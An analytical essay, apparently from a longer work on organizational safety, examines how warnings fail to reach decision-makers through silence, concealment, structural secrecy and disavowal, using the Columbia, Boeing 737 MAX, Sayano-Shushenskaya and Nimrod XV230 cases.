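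Flight 243 may not have been as unforeseeable as this suggests. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance, while the airline said it had followed all the rules. The investigators also reported that a passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding and had not told anyone. If she had, the crew might not have taken off. But airlines do not normally ask passengers about cracks, so the analysts had no access to her observation, and it would not have shown that their theory of cracks was wrong.

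If Downer is right, some accidents that look like unknown knowns are really unknown unknowns, and listening better would not have prevented them. Columbia is not a good example of this, because NASA's belief that foam could not break a carbon panel was not well founded. Nobody had tested it with large pieces. More importantly, engineers could have found the hole by inspecting the wing, even without a correct theory of how foam damages carbon.

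### Five real concerns in a thousand

Even so, an organization cannot look into everything. Suppose that the staff of a company raise 1,000 concerns, of which 5 point to a real danger of a serious accident. The company has a team that decides which concerns to check. The team is good at its job and flags 4 of the 5 real concerns, but it also flags 10 percent of the other 995, or about 99.5 on average. The share of flagged concerns that are real is then

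4 / (4 + 99.5) ≈ 3.9 percent

or about 1 in 26. After an accident, an investigator finds the one concern that was real and wonders how anybody could have ignored it. But a manager who dismissed every flagged concern unread would have been right about 25 times out of 26.

A manager could be right that often and still be making a bad decision. A check is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it would avert multiplied by the chance that the concern is real, which here is about 4 percent. If a fire at the peroxide warehouse would cost $10 million, the company should be willing to pay up to about $386,000 to check a flagged concern. That easily justifies a $5,000 load test of the generator, but closing the warehouse for a month at a cost of $500,000 would require more evidence.

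This assumes that a check always finds the danger and that the company can then always prevent the loss. If the company can prevent the loss only half the time, the limit drops to about 2 percent. If the team flags 30 percent of the harmless concerns instead of 10, only about 1 flagged concern in 76 is real, and the limit is 1.3 percent. More concerns would raise the total cost without changing these percentages, which matters for AI companies because they have many incidents to deal with.

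No company knows these numbers exactly. It can learn from its own checks how often flagged concerns turn out to be harmless, but it may learn about the real hazards it missed only when they cause accidents. The calculation is still useful because the cost of a check is usually much easier to estimate than the chance of a disaster. If a check is cheap enough, the company can decide to run it without settling how likely the disaster is.

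### A test that ignores the outcome

This suggests that we can judge a decision without hindsight by asking whether an easy check was available, whether someone with relevant knowledge requested it, and whether the organization refused. Investigators can answer these questions from records made before anyone knew the outcome, so the verdict on the managers would have been the same if Columbia had landed safely.

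What NASA knew during the flight mostly justified taking pictures of Columbia. The military had begun to look for suitable cameras when NASA cancelled the request. The crew would mainly have had to turn the orbiter and interrupt some experiments. Even the most reassuring expert gave figures that supported doing so. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom the managers trusted, wrote on 22 January that deep damage could destroy the orbiter at about 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on its underside, or 1 to 2 percent. He did not expect the damage to be that deep. But if he had put the chance of deep damage at only 1 in 10, and the foam could have hit any tile, the risk of losing Columbia would still have been between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,200. Even a risk that small of losing seven people and an orbiter is much worse than interrupting some experiments.

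It is less clear whether managers refused the request for pictures. Ham has said publicly that she did not know the Debris Assessment Team wanted them, and Rocha had sent the request through his own engineering department instead of the flight's chain of command. But managers asked who wanted the pictures rather than whether they would be useful. The organization as a whole refused the request, even if no single manager knowingly did.

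The pictures also might not have saved anyone. Ham thought nothing could be done about a damaged wing, but no one studied the question during the flight. Afterwards NASA worked out that the crew could have made their air last in orbit until 15 February, and that Atlantis might have been ready to fetch them by 10 February if people had worked around the clock. Astronauts might also have tried to plug the hole with scraps of metal and a bag of frozen water, a repair that NASA rated as high risk.

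The rescue plan assumed that managers would ask for pictures by 18 January, that the pictures would be inconclusive, and that astronauts would find the hole on a spacewalk on 20 January. The Board thought a rescue was conceivable if managers had been certain of the damage before 22 January, the seventh day of the flight and the day they cancelled the request for pictures. Page's request on 17 January came early enough for this, but Rocha's, on the afternoon of 21 January, probably did not. Cancelling the request was a bad decision given what managers could have known at the time, but it may not have caused the crew's deaths.

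The test is inconclusive for the October 2002 decision to keep flying. The photo analysts asked for a stricter classification, and managers refused. However, classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly might have delayed the next launch, whose crew had to relieve astronauts on the space station, so the request wasn't clearly easy to grant. To decide whether the delay was worth it, someone would have had to estimate the danger from the foam, and hindsight distorts that kind of judgment.

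The test also does not apply when nobody makes a request. As far as the Board's account shows, no one had proposed firing large pieces of foam at a carbon panel before the accident, so there was no request to refuse. An organization could therefore do well on the test by discouraging requests. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that they had not pressed their concerns harder because they expected their colleagues and managers to ridicule them.

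## Silence and concealment

Rodney Rocha wrote an e-mail about the refused request for pictures of Columbia but never sent it, although no reporting rule stopped him. Structural secrecy happens without anyone deciding to withhold information, so it cannot explain Rocha's silence or a manager who tells an inspector that a valve works while knowing that it doesn't.

Rocha kept *silent*, meaning he recognized a concern, could have passed it to someone with authority, and chose not to. The manager with the valve *conceals*, because he wants the inspector to believe something false. Poor communication differs from both because the person with the information assumes that others already have it or does not see why it matters.

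All three can leave the same gap in a hazard log. They differ in what the person with the knowledge was thinking, which investigators can rarely observe, so they rely on indirect evidence. An unsent draft or a frank interview suggests silence. Concealment is likely if someone made a statement they knew to be false, told a colleague to keep something from a third person, or prepared one version for insiders and another for outsiders.

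### Fear and futility

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term *organizational silence* in an article of that name in 2000. They argued that most of a workforce may withhold concerns, rather than just a few timid people, because employees come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it is useless. Managers encourage both beliefs if they dislike criticism, assume that they know best and regard disagreement as unhealthy. Employees see what happens to colleagues who object and tell each other about it, so a newcomer can learn to keep quiet without ever being rebuffed. Managers then hear no objections and may conclude that everyone agrees. The article was theoretical and contained no new data.

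People hold back bad news even when they have little to fear from the recipient. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in 1970 and called it the *MUM effect*, from keeping "mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, participants learned that another volunteer should phone home for either good news or bad news. They were more likely to tell him that the news was good than that it was bad, although nobody could have blamed them for the bad news.

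A mild reluctance of this kind matters more in a hierarchy because its effect compounds at each level. Suppose messages must pass through four managers to reach the directors, and each manager passes on 95 percent of good news and 80 percent of bad news. The directors will hear 81 percent (0.95⁴) of the good news but only 41 percent (0.8⁴) of the bad.

In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance, media, pharmaceuticals and advertising. Of the 40, 34 (85 percent) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Their most common reasons were:

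- fear of being labelled or seen in a bad light (30 percent);
- fear of damaging a relationship (27.5 percent);
- a feeling that it would do no good (25 percent);
- fear of retaliation or punishment (22.5 percent).

These percentages represent 12, 11, 10 and 9 of the 40 people interviewed, so their order means very little. But worries about reputation and relationships were at least as common as fear of punishment. A company could promise never to dismiss anyone for raising a concern and still leave most of these reasons for silence in place. However, the interviews covered workplace issues in general, including colleagues' performance and pay, and people may behave differently when lives are at stake.

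### Do people speak up about safety?

Survey evidence from aviation suggests that both motives, futility and fear, also discourage employees from reporting safety concerns. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, cites a draft survey of safety employees at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Of those who responded, 49 percent believed that safety concerns or incidents would not be addressed, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report them.

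The Committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its *authorized representatives*, Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In February 2024, an expert panel that reviewed Boeing's safety culture for the FAA reported that the company had since reorganized how these employees were supervised. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them.

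In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing later said that submissions to its internal reporting channel in the first two months of that year were up about 500 percent from a year earlier. Employees may have been withholding many concerns, or the accident and the company's appeals may have made them look harder for problems, and the number of reports alone is not enough to tell which.

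Surveys record what people think they or their colleagues would do. Mark Noort, Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie (2021) studied what people had said, using transcripts of cockpit voice recordings from 172 aviation accidents. Someone in the crew had voiced a safety concern in all but two of them. Across the 172 accidents, silence was therefore seldom the whole problem, and how the others responded mattered too. But a co-pilot who can see a mountain ahead has a much stronger reason to speak than an engineer with doubts about a design that will not fly for years.

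### Chernov and Sornette's disasters

In 2007 Dmitry Chernov, a specialist in corporate communication, was teaching managers at RusHydro, a Russian hydroelectric company, how to inform the public after an accident. A senior manager asked him what executives should do if their own subordinates would not tell them what had happened. Chernov could not answer, and the question got him interested in concealment. RusHydro's station managers liked to send reassuring reports, so headquarters had already assigned the company's security service to gather independent information on its more than 50 power stations.

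On 17 August 2009, a turbine's rotor shot out of its housing at RusHydro's Sayano-Shushenskaya station. Water flooded the turbine hall and 75 workers died. In the doctoral thesis *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*, Chernov (2015) reports that the station's managers had known about abnormal vibrations in this turbine for months and had not warned headquarters.

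This looks like concealment, but the same account offers another explanation: managers may have thought the vibration was harmless. Vibration had gradually weakened the bolts on the turbine's cover. The same problem had caused an incident at the Nurek station in Soviet Tajikistan in 1983, but the ministry did not circulate the information widely, and operators of similar turbines came to regard minor vibrations as normal. The reassuring reports show that managers at RusHydro habitually kept bad news to themselves, but not that they recognized the vibration as dangerous.

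Chernov and Sornette studied 45 past disasters, from the Vajont dam in Italy in 1963 to Fukushima in 2011 and beyond industry to financial collapses and epidemics, along with five continuing cases. The thesis lists the recurring causes under 30 headings in five groups:

| Group | Headings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the organization | 9 | Deregulation; cosy relations between officials and industry; fear of mass panic |
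| Inside the organization | 10 | "No bad news" culture; permanent rush; habituation to risk |
| Channels for risk information | 4 | Long chains of communication; no incentives for whistleblowers |
| Risk assessment and knowledge | 4 | Too many unconfirmed alerts; ignorance of earlier accidents |
| Personal traits | 3 | Wanting to look good to superiors; fear of prosecution |

The two also published much of this work as a book, *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (2015), but many of the causes they list have little to do with concealment. Someone who fears prosecution has a reason to hide a fault, but a message can also get lost in a long chain of communication when everybody wanted to deliver it, and people who have grown used to a risk no longer think there is anything to report. Chernov says that the distortion was sometimes deliberate and sometimes not. The list is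 therefore a good guide to what can keep a warning from decision-makers, but not to how often they were misled on purpose. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from such disasters, similarly puts "poor risk perception or active concealment of risk" into a single item on its list of preconditions.

Charles Perrow's objection to Turner applies here too, since nearly all the cases ended badly. Suppose 80 percent of the companies that had disasters also had a "no bad news" culture. If 80 percent of comparable companies without disasters also have that culture, it makes no difference to the risk. If only 20 percent do, then (for rare disasters) a company with the culture is about 16 times as likely to have a disaster as a company without it. Studying only disasters can't show which of these is true.

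Chernov and Sornette chose the five continuing cases as examples of concealment, so these cases do not provide a comparison. They include shale energy, genetically modified organisms and the software industry's handling of security flaws. The thesis also describes a few successes in managing risk information. One is Toyota's production system, but Toyota also appears among the examples of concealment.

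The selection probably also makes concealment look more common, relative to silence, than it is. After a disaster, investigators can demand e-mails and question witnesses under oath. They may find a false report in the files, but an employee who thought of raising a concern and didn't usually leaves no record of it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated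 that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

The plane had two of these *angle-of-attack* sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to "suppress many safety activities" around MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives enough detail to examine this claim item by item, and the items differ considerably.

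#### The ten-second test

In November 2012, a Boeing engineer summarized simulator tests in which the stabilizer ran away during a steep turn, as it might if MCAS activated by mistake. One test pilot, helped by a colleague, reacted in about four seconds, the time FAA guidance assumes pilots will need. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA uses this word for failures it expects to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

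The engineer asked whether pilots trained on MCAS would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and "step up to catastrophic". Boeing kept the lower rating, "hazardous", on the assumption that pilots would have training and work as a team. One slow reaction is little evidence of how often pilots would react slowly, but it shows that a professional test pilot could.

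Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated the result in six versions of an internal document on the requirements for MCAS. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents. The Committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing could find no record of sending the FAA the documents. Boeing said that no rule required it to inform the FAA. The programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, said they had not known about the result either.

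What happened inside Boeing fits structural secrecy, not silence or concealment. The engineer reported the result and asked the right question, and colleagues kept the finding on file for years, but it did not reach the two managers who approved the system. Although Teal was responsible for the design, none of the engineers reported to him directly.

It is harder to say why the FAA never heard about the result. The Committee lists this under "Culture of Concealment" but cites no message in which someone decided to keep the result from the FAA. The four representatives may have been afraid, thought the lower rating settled the matter, or believed it was not their job to pass the result on. The 2016 survey makes fear plausible for representatives in general, but it doesn't show whether these four were afraid.

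#### An addition to Speed Trim

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the total discount could have reached $391 million.

In May 2013, someone complained in a Boeing tracking database that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". In June, the team that discussed the complaint noted that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. An authorized representative agreed.

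Boeing replied that it had not hidden anything. It said its employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about MCAS by name over many years, and had expressly called it new. In 2014, for instance, they explained it to Southwest in two slides of a 75-page presentation. The Committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, and that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system. A review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that the information had reached separate groups in fragments. None of the FAA's 88 issue papers on features of the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

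This is the best evidence of intent in the case, because the team put the plan in writing, stated their motive, and had one version for insiders and another for outsiders. But they intended to avoid attention and cost. Nothing in the minutes suggests that they thought MCAS was dangerous, and in 2013 it was much weaker than the version on the planes that crashed. They were playing down how new MCAS was, and perhaps did not realize that this would also make a hazard harder to find. It is unclear how much difference the plan made, since the FAA's offices might have failed to combine their information anyway.

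#### The enlargement of March 2016

MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. After test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Leverkuhn and Teal approved the change on the morning of 30 March 2016. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

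In December 2015, one of the authorized representatives asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, he also questioned its repeated activation. When another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting on 22 June concluded that no redesign was needed, and Boeing later explained that its experts had expected crews to manage with familiar techniques. The failure came from colleagues' bad judgement about the evidence rather than from silence, since the engineers spoke up and received an answer. The representative did not take his concerns to the FAA, and no specific rule required him to.

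About three hours after the change was approved, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, e-mailed the FAA to ask whether Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which was no longer true after the change. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change, and the Committee could not establish whether Forkner knew. Leverkuhn and Teal said someone should have told him, but neither was certain that anyone had.

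That November, after seeing MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2017 he e-mailed the FAA to ask it to remove MCAS from another training document, the table of differences between the old and new planes. Ignorance could explain his e-mail of March 2016, but it is much harder to explain the one of January 2017 that way. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2021. His lawyers said that the simulator had been malfunctioning and that Boeing's engineers had never told him MCAS had been expanded. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him on all four counts.

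The acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The FAA officials responsible for training may still have lacked the information. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw this during test flights. But in a 2021 settlement of a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. Both statements could be true if one part of the FAA knew and another did not. On this evidence, poor communication inside Boeing is the most likely explanation for what happened in March 2016, while concealment in January 2017 is plausible but unproven.

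#### The warning light

The MAX was supposed to have an alert that lit up when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard equipment, but the software displayed it only on planes with an optional gauge, and fewer than 20 percent of customers' planes had that gauge. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the problem.

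Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. Its engineers and pilots reviewed the problem and decided to delay the repair until 2020, to coincide with a new version of the plane. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing wrote a notice for the airlines but never sent it, and the software supplier believed Boeing had told them. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes on which it knew the alert did not work. A manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as if it worked.

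Boeing said that the alert was not necessary for safety and that senior leaders learned of the fault only after the crash. The FAA's acting head agreed that safety rules did not require the alert, but said that every plane had to have a working one because it was part of the approved design.

The case for concealment is stronger here than for the simulator test, because people at Boeing knew something their customers did not, and the customers received a false description. But nobody has explained why Boeing didn't send the notice. Someone may have withheld it to avoid embarrassment or dropped it as a low-priority task, and the manual's writers may have repeated standard text without checking it. The Committee says Boeing "knowingly deceived" the pilots, but its evidence shows only that Boeing knew and did not tell them.

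On the evening before the crash, MCAS had also pushed the nose down on the same plane's previous flight. The crew regained control only because a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told them to cut the power to the stabilizer. A working alert on that flight might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the runaway stabilizer or the switches the crew had used to stop it. The next crew therefore took off without the most useful thing that anyone at Lion Air had learned about the plane. Nothing in the Committee's account suggests that the captain meant to hide it.

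## Disavowal: knowing and acting as if one did not know

Boeing's manual for Lion Air may have described the faulty warning light as working simply because its writers copied old text. But people sometimes acknowledge a fact, have no wish to deceive anyone, and still act as though it were false. This is called *disavowal*. Black (2025), in *Examining the mechanism of disavowal and its two forms*, gives the example of people who smoke or drink heavily although they are fully aware of the harm.

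### "I know well, but all the same"

Sigmund Freud described disavowal (*Verleugnung*) in a 1927 essay on fetishism. In his theory, a boy believes that his mother has a penis, then discovers that she does not. He finds this so disturbing that he refuses to accept it, but he does not forget it either. Black quotes Freud's line that the boy has "retained that belief, but he has also given it up". A fetish, an object that stands in for what is missing, lets him keep both attitudes. One can recognize this state of mind without accepting Freud's story about childhood. Disavowal differs from repression in that the person can still say what the fact is, whereas someone who has repressed it cannot bring it to mind.

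In the 1960s the French psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni summed up disavowal as "I know well, but all the same". His main example came from the autobiography of Don Talayesva, a Hopi man from Arizona. Hopi children learned that the masked kachina dancers who visited their village were spirits. At their initiation, they found out that the dancers were their own fathers and uncles. They kept up the ceremony anyway. In Mannoni's reading, they knew well that the dancers were their relatives, but all the same believed that the spirits were present in the dance.

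A usable definition of disavowal also requires that a person who is reminded of the fact agrees that it is true and goes on as before. This condition excludes inattention, which often makes people act inconsistently with what they know. Someone who writes last year's date on a cheque in January knows what year it is, but will correct the mistake as soon as anyone mentions it.

### Žižek on Abu Ghraib

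In 2004, after photographs appeared of American soldiers humiliating and torturing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Slavoj Žižek connected disavowal with Donald Rumsfeld's remarks about the known and the unknown. Rumsfeld had worried about unknown unknowns, such as unforeseen threats from Saddam Hussein. In *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture*, Žižek answered that the greater danger came from unknown knowns, by which he meant disavowed beliefs and "obscene practices we pretend not to know about".

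As evidence, he cited months of Red Cross reports of abuses in Iraqi military prisons, which the authorities had ignored. According to the version of the essay in the London Review of Books, the reports went to both the American and the British authorities. The photographs also reminded him of initiation rituals in American army units and schools. He concluded that the soldiers had acted out a side of American culture that everyone knew about but that public values officially excluded.

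The Red Cross reports are the better evidence because they show that a warning arrived, but they do not show what officials thought of it. An official might have left a report unread, disbelieved it, or hoped that it would never become public. Žižek writes that the authorities admitted the crimes only because the media had exposed them, which sounds more like concealment than disavowal. The resemblance to initiation rituals is even weaker evidence of what any particular official knew.

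Žižek also conflates two ideas by identifying unknown knowns with the Freudian unconscious, meaning knowledge that people do not know they have, while describing them as things people pretend not to know. Nobody can pretend not to know something they are unaware of knowing, and Mannoni's formula fits only the pretence.

### The cynic and the fetishist

Black argues that Žižek's work also conflates two forms of disavowal. In *cynical disavowal*, people think they see through a belief but act on it anyway, and distance themselves from it by leaving others to believe it. Examples are a parent without faith who pretends to believe in God for the sake of the children, and a person who calls superstition nonsense but keeps a horseshoe over the door.

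In *fetishistic disavowal*, people accept the fact openly, and an object makes it bearable. Black retells Žižek's story of a man who could talk calmly about his wife's death from cancer as long as he was holding her pet hamster. When the hamster died six months later, he broke down and was hospitalized. Another example is an outlaw biker's club patch, which the biker will describe as both a piece of cloth and sacred.

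Suppose two engineers work on the safety case for the peroxide warehouse. The cynical one says that nobody with any experience takes such documents seriously, but the regulator likes them. The other discusses the flood risk frankly, but feels calm about it because there is a thick, signed binder on the subject. If the binder disappeared, the cynic would not mind, but the other engineer would start to worry about floods.

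The philosopher Alenka Zupančič, whose argument Black discusses, holds that knowing about a problem can itself help people ignore it. They acknowledge the problem, feel that this is enough, and are then free to forget it. If that happens with hazard logs, writing a hazard down could make people less likely to deal with it. Black's examples come mostly from politics and popular culture, so applying the argument to engineers is a conjecture that would need testing.

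### Ignorance, lies and wilful blindness

From the outside, disavowal can look like several other things. In each row of this table, the manager of the warehouse approves an emergency plan that depends on a generator standing in a flood plain:

| | What the manager knows and does |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Has never heard that the site floods |
| Lying | Knows that it floods and tells the fire inspector that it doesn't |
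| Wilful blindness | Suspects that it floods and cancels a survey so as not to find out |
| Knowing acceptance | Reads the survey, compares the cost of moving the generator with the risk, and records a decision to leave it |
| Disavowal | Remarks at lunch that a flood would drown the generator, and that afternoon approves a plan for floods that relies on it |

Wilful blindness has the most exact definition because courts need one. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. Disavowal differs from wilful blindness because people who disavow a fact already know it and have no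 need to avoid the evidence.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished three kinds of denial in *States of Denial* (2001), his study of how people respond to atrocities and suffering. In *literal denial*, people say the event did not happen. In *interpretive denial*, they admit the facts but give them a milder name, as NASA's managers did when they called foam damage a "turnaround" issue. In *implicatory denial*, they accept both the facts and the usual description but reject what follows from them, for example by saying it is somebody else's job to act.

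Disavowal is closest to implicatory denial, but Cohen's deniers often have an excuse, which a critic can examine and perhaps refute. The manager at lunch offers none and may not feel the need for one. Disavowal also differs from normalization of deviance, in which people come to believe that the danger is small.

### Can an organization disavow something?

The argument that organizations can disavow facts has three premises:

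1. The organization has recorded the fact.
2. Its members would admit the fact if somebody asked them.
3. Its procedures go ahead as though the fact were absent.

All three premises can be true of an organization in which nobody disavows anything. If the survey is in the property department's files and the emergency planners have never seen it, the organization has a record that its plans leave out, but the cause is structural secrecy. The first premise therefore has to be that the people who made the decision knew the fact themselves.

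The second premise is hard to check because it concerns what people would have said. After an accident, people know the outcome and may have taken legal advice. Before one, an employee might admit a problem to a friend but not to an inspector. The best evidence is something people wrote or did privately before the loss. If the warehouse staff move their own cars uphill whenever heavy rain is forecast, they clearly expect the yard to flood. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham wrote an e-mail calling the justification for flying with foam losses "lousy". The e-mail predates the loss, but it criticizes an argument, and Ham could still have accepted the argument's conclusion.

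The third premise is the easiest to confirm because investigators can read the procedures. They then have to rule out that the decision-makers knowingly accepted the risk, by looking for any record that they weighed it.

One objection is that a psychoanalytic concept does not apply to institutions, because they have no childhood or unconscious. Mannoni's example partly answers this, because a whole village kept the kachinas "present" by performing a ceremony together. A procedure can work the same way. Every member of a review board may privately think a form is meaningless, while the organization still uses it to release aircraft for flight.

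Freud explained disavowal by saying that the boy could not bear what he had learned. In an organization, we have to look for the cause in ordinary things like deadlines, budgets and the embarrassment of stopping. Once we have found those causes, the word "disavowal" describes the pattern but doesn't explain it any further.

The more serious objection is that nobody could refute a diagnosis of disavowal, because it can be upheld whether managers admit that they knew or deny it. Žižek's hamster story lends itself to this abuse. He recommends asking anyone who claims to accept reality as it is, "where is your hamster?", which presumes that there must be one.

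To be worth using, the diagnosis has to rule something out. These observations would count against it:

- The people who decided did not know the fact, or sincerely believed that it was harmless.
- When somebody put the fact in front of them next to the decision, they changed the decision.
- They had written down a reason for accepting the risk, and the reason matched what they said in private.

The pattern of mistakes can also help distinguish disavowal from carelessness. If analysts are merely hurried or unskilled, they should rate some hazards too high and others too low. Suppose that an audit finds 20 wrong ratings, all of them too low. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so carelessness alone would be a poor explanation. Disavowal could explain the pattern, but so could *confirmation bias*, the tendency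 to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks, which also pushes errors in one direction. To tell these two apart, we need to know whether the analysts really believed that the hazards were small, as people with confirmation bias do.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and then exploded. All 14 people on board died. XV230 had been the first Nimrod to enter service, in 1969. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

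The fire started in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, an enclosed space near the wing that the crew could not reach. A duct carrying very hot air ran through the bay, close to fuel pipes, and there was no system to put out a fire there. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the duct. He considered a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely source. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, and BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave was unsure where the fuel came from but had no doubt about the duct's role in the fire.

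Regulations from 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Nimrod's took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems did the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group that managed the fleet, did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

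The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". A hazard could have both labels, so between 40 and 70 percent had at least one. Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot duct, had both. The summary finds that BAE Systems gave the impression of having finished and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone.

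The project team did not read the reports carefully. It later rated H73 as "Tolerable", which the Review considered plainly wrong. QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in the work, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the complete safety case was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

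The Review traces much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because people already believed the aircraft was safe, they treated the analysis as paperwork.

The maintainers could have told the analysts that fuel couplings often leaked. The safety case rated a fuel leak as "improbable", supposedly based on in-service data, and put the chance of a coupling leak at one in a million flying hours. But there were about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had one a fortnight. If the rate was meant for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night. If it was meant for each coupling, the gap is smaller, but the Military Aviation Authority still judged the figure far too optimistic.

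People had also noticed the more likely source of the fuel. The Authority's manual notes that a valve could expel fuel during air-to-air refuelling, and that in-service experience had shown this fuel running back along the outside of the fuselage and re-entering through joints. According to FlightGlobal, the RAF confirmed that flight testing had identified a risk of vented fuel reaching the hot pipe.

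The most striking warning came in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress and analysts had four months left to reopen H73. A post-flight check found that a hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, had ruptured. According to a government answer in Parliament, which Da4orce copied to a forum in *Nimrod Information*, a local inquiry blamed corrosion and recommended new ducts for the whole fleet as soon as possible. However, Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that nobody considered what the rupture meant for the safety case, and that the Ministry tended to treat incidents as one-offs.

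### Was it disavowal?

Judging by the records, the Nimrod case looks like a good example of disavowal. The organizations had recorded the hazard as unresolved, and the aircraft kept flying as if someone had resolved it. But BAE Systems' staff, the project team and QinetiQ knew different things, so disavowal has to be shown for each of them separately.

Some people at BAE Systems knew how many hazards were open and gave their customer a different impression. If the Review is right that they did so deliberately, that was concealment. The project team had been misled and had not read the reports properly, which is closer to ignorance. The team would have been wilfully blind only if it had suspected a problem and avoided the reports for that reason, but the Review's summary describes it as sloppy and complacent.

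George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained a mistake. According to Army Technology, he testified that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. He also said that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe if they had known then what they knew later, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. His claim not to have known counts against disavowal, although he had an obvious interest in making it and made it after the accident. The Review's summary mentions no earlier document in which he or his colleagues called the duct dangerous.

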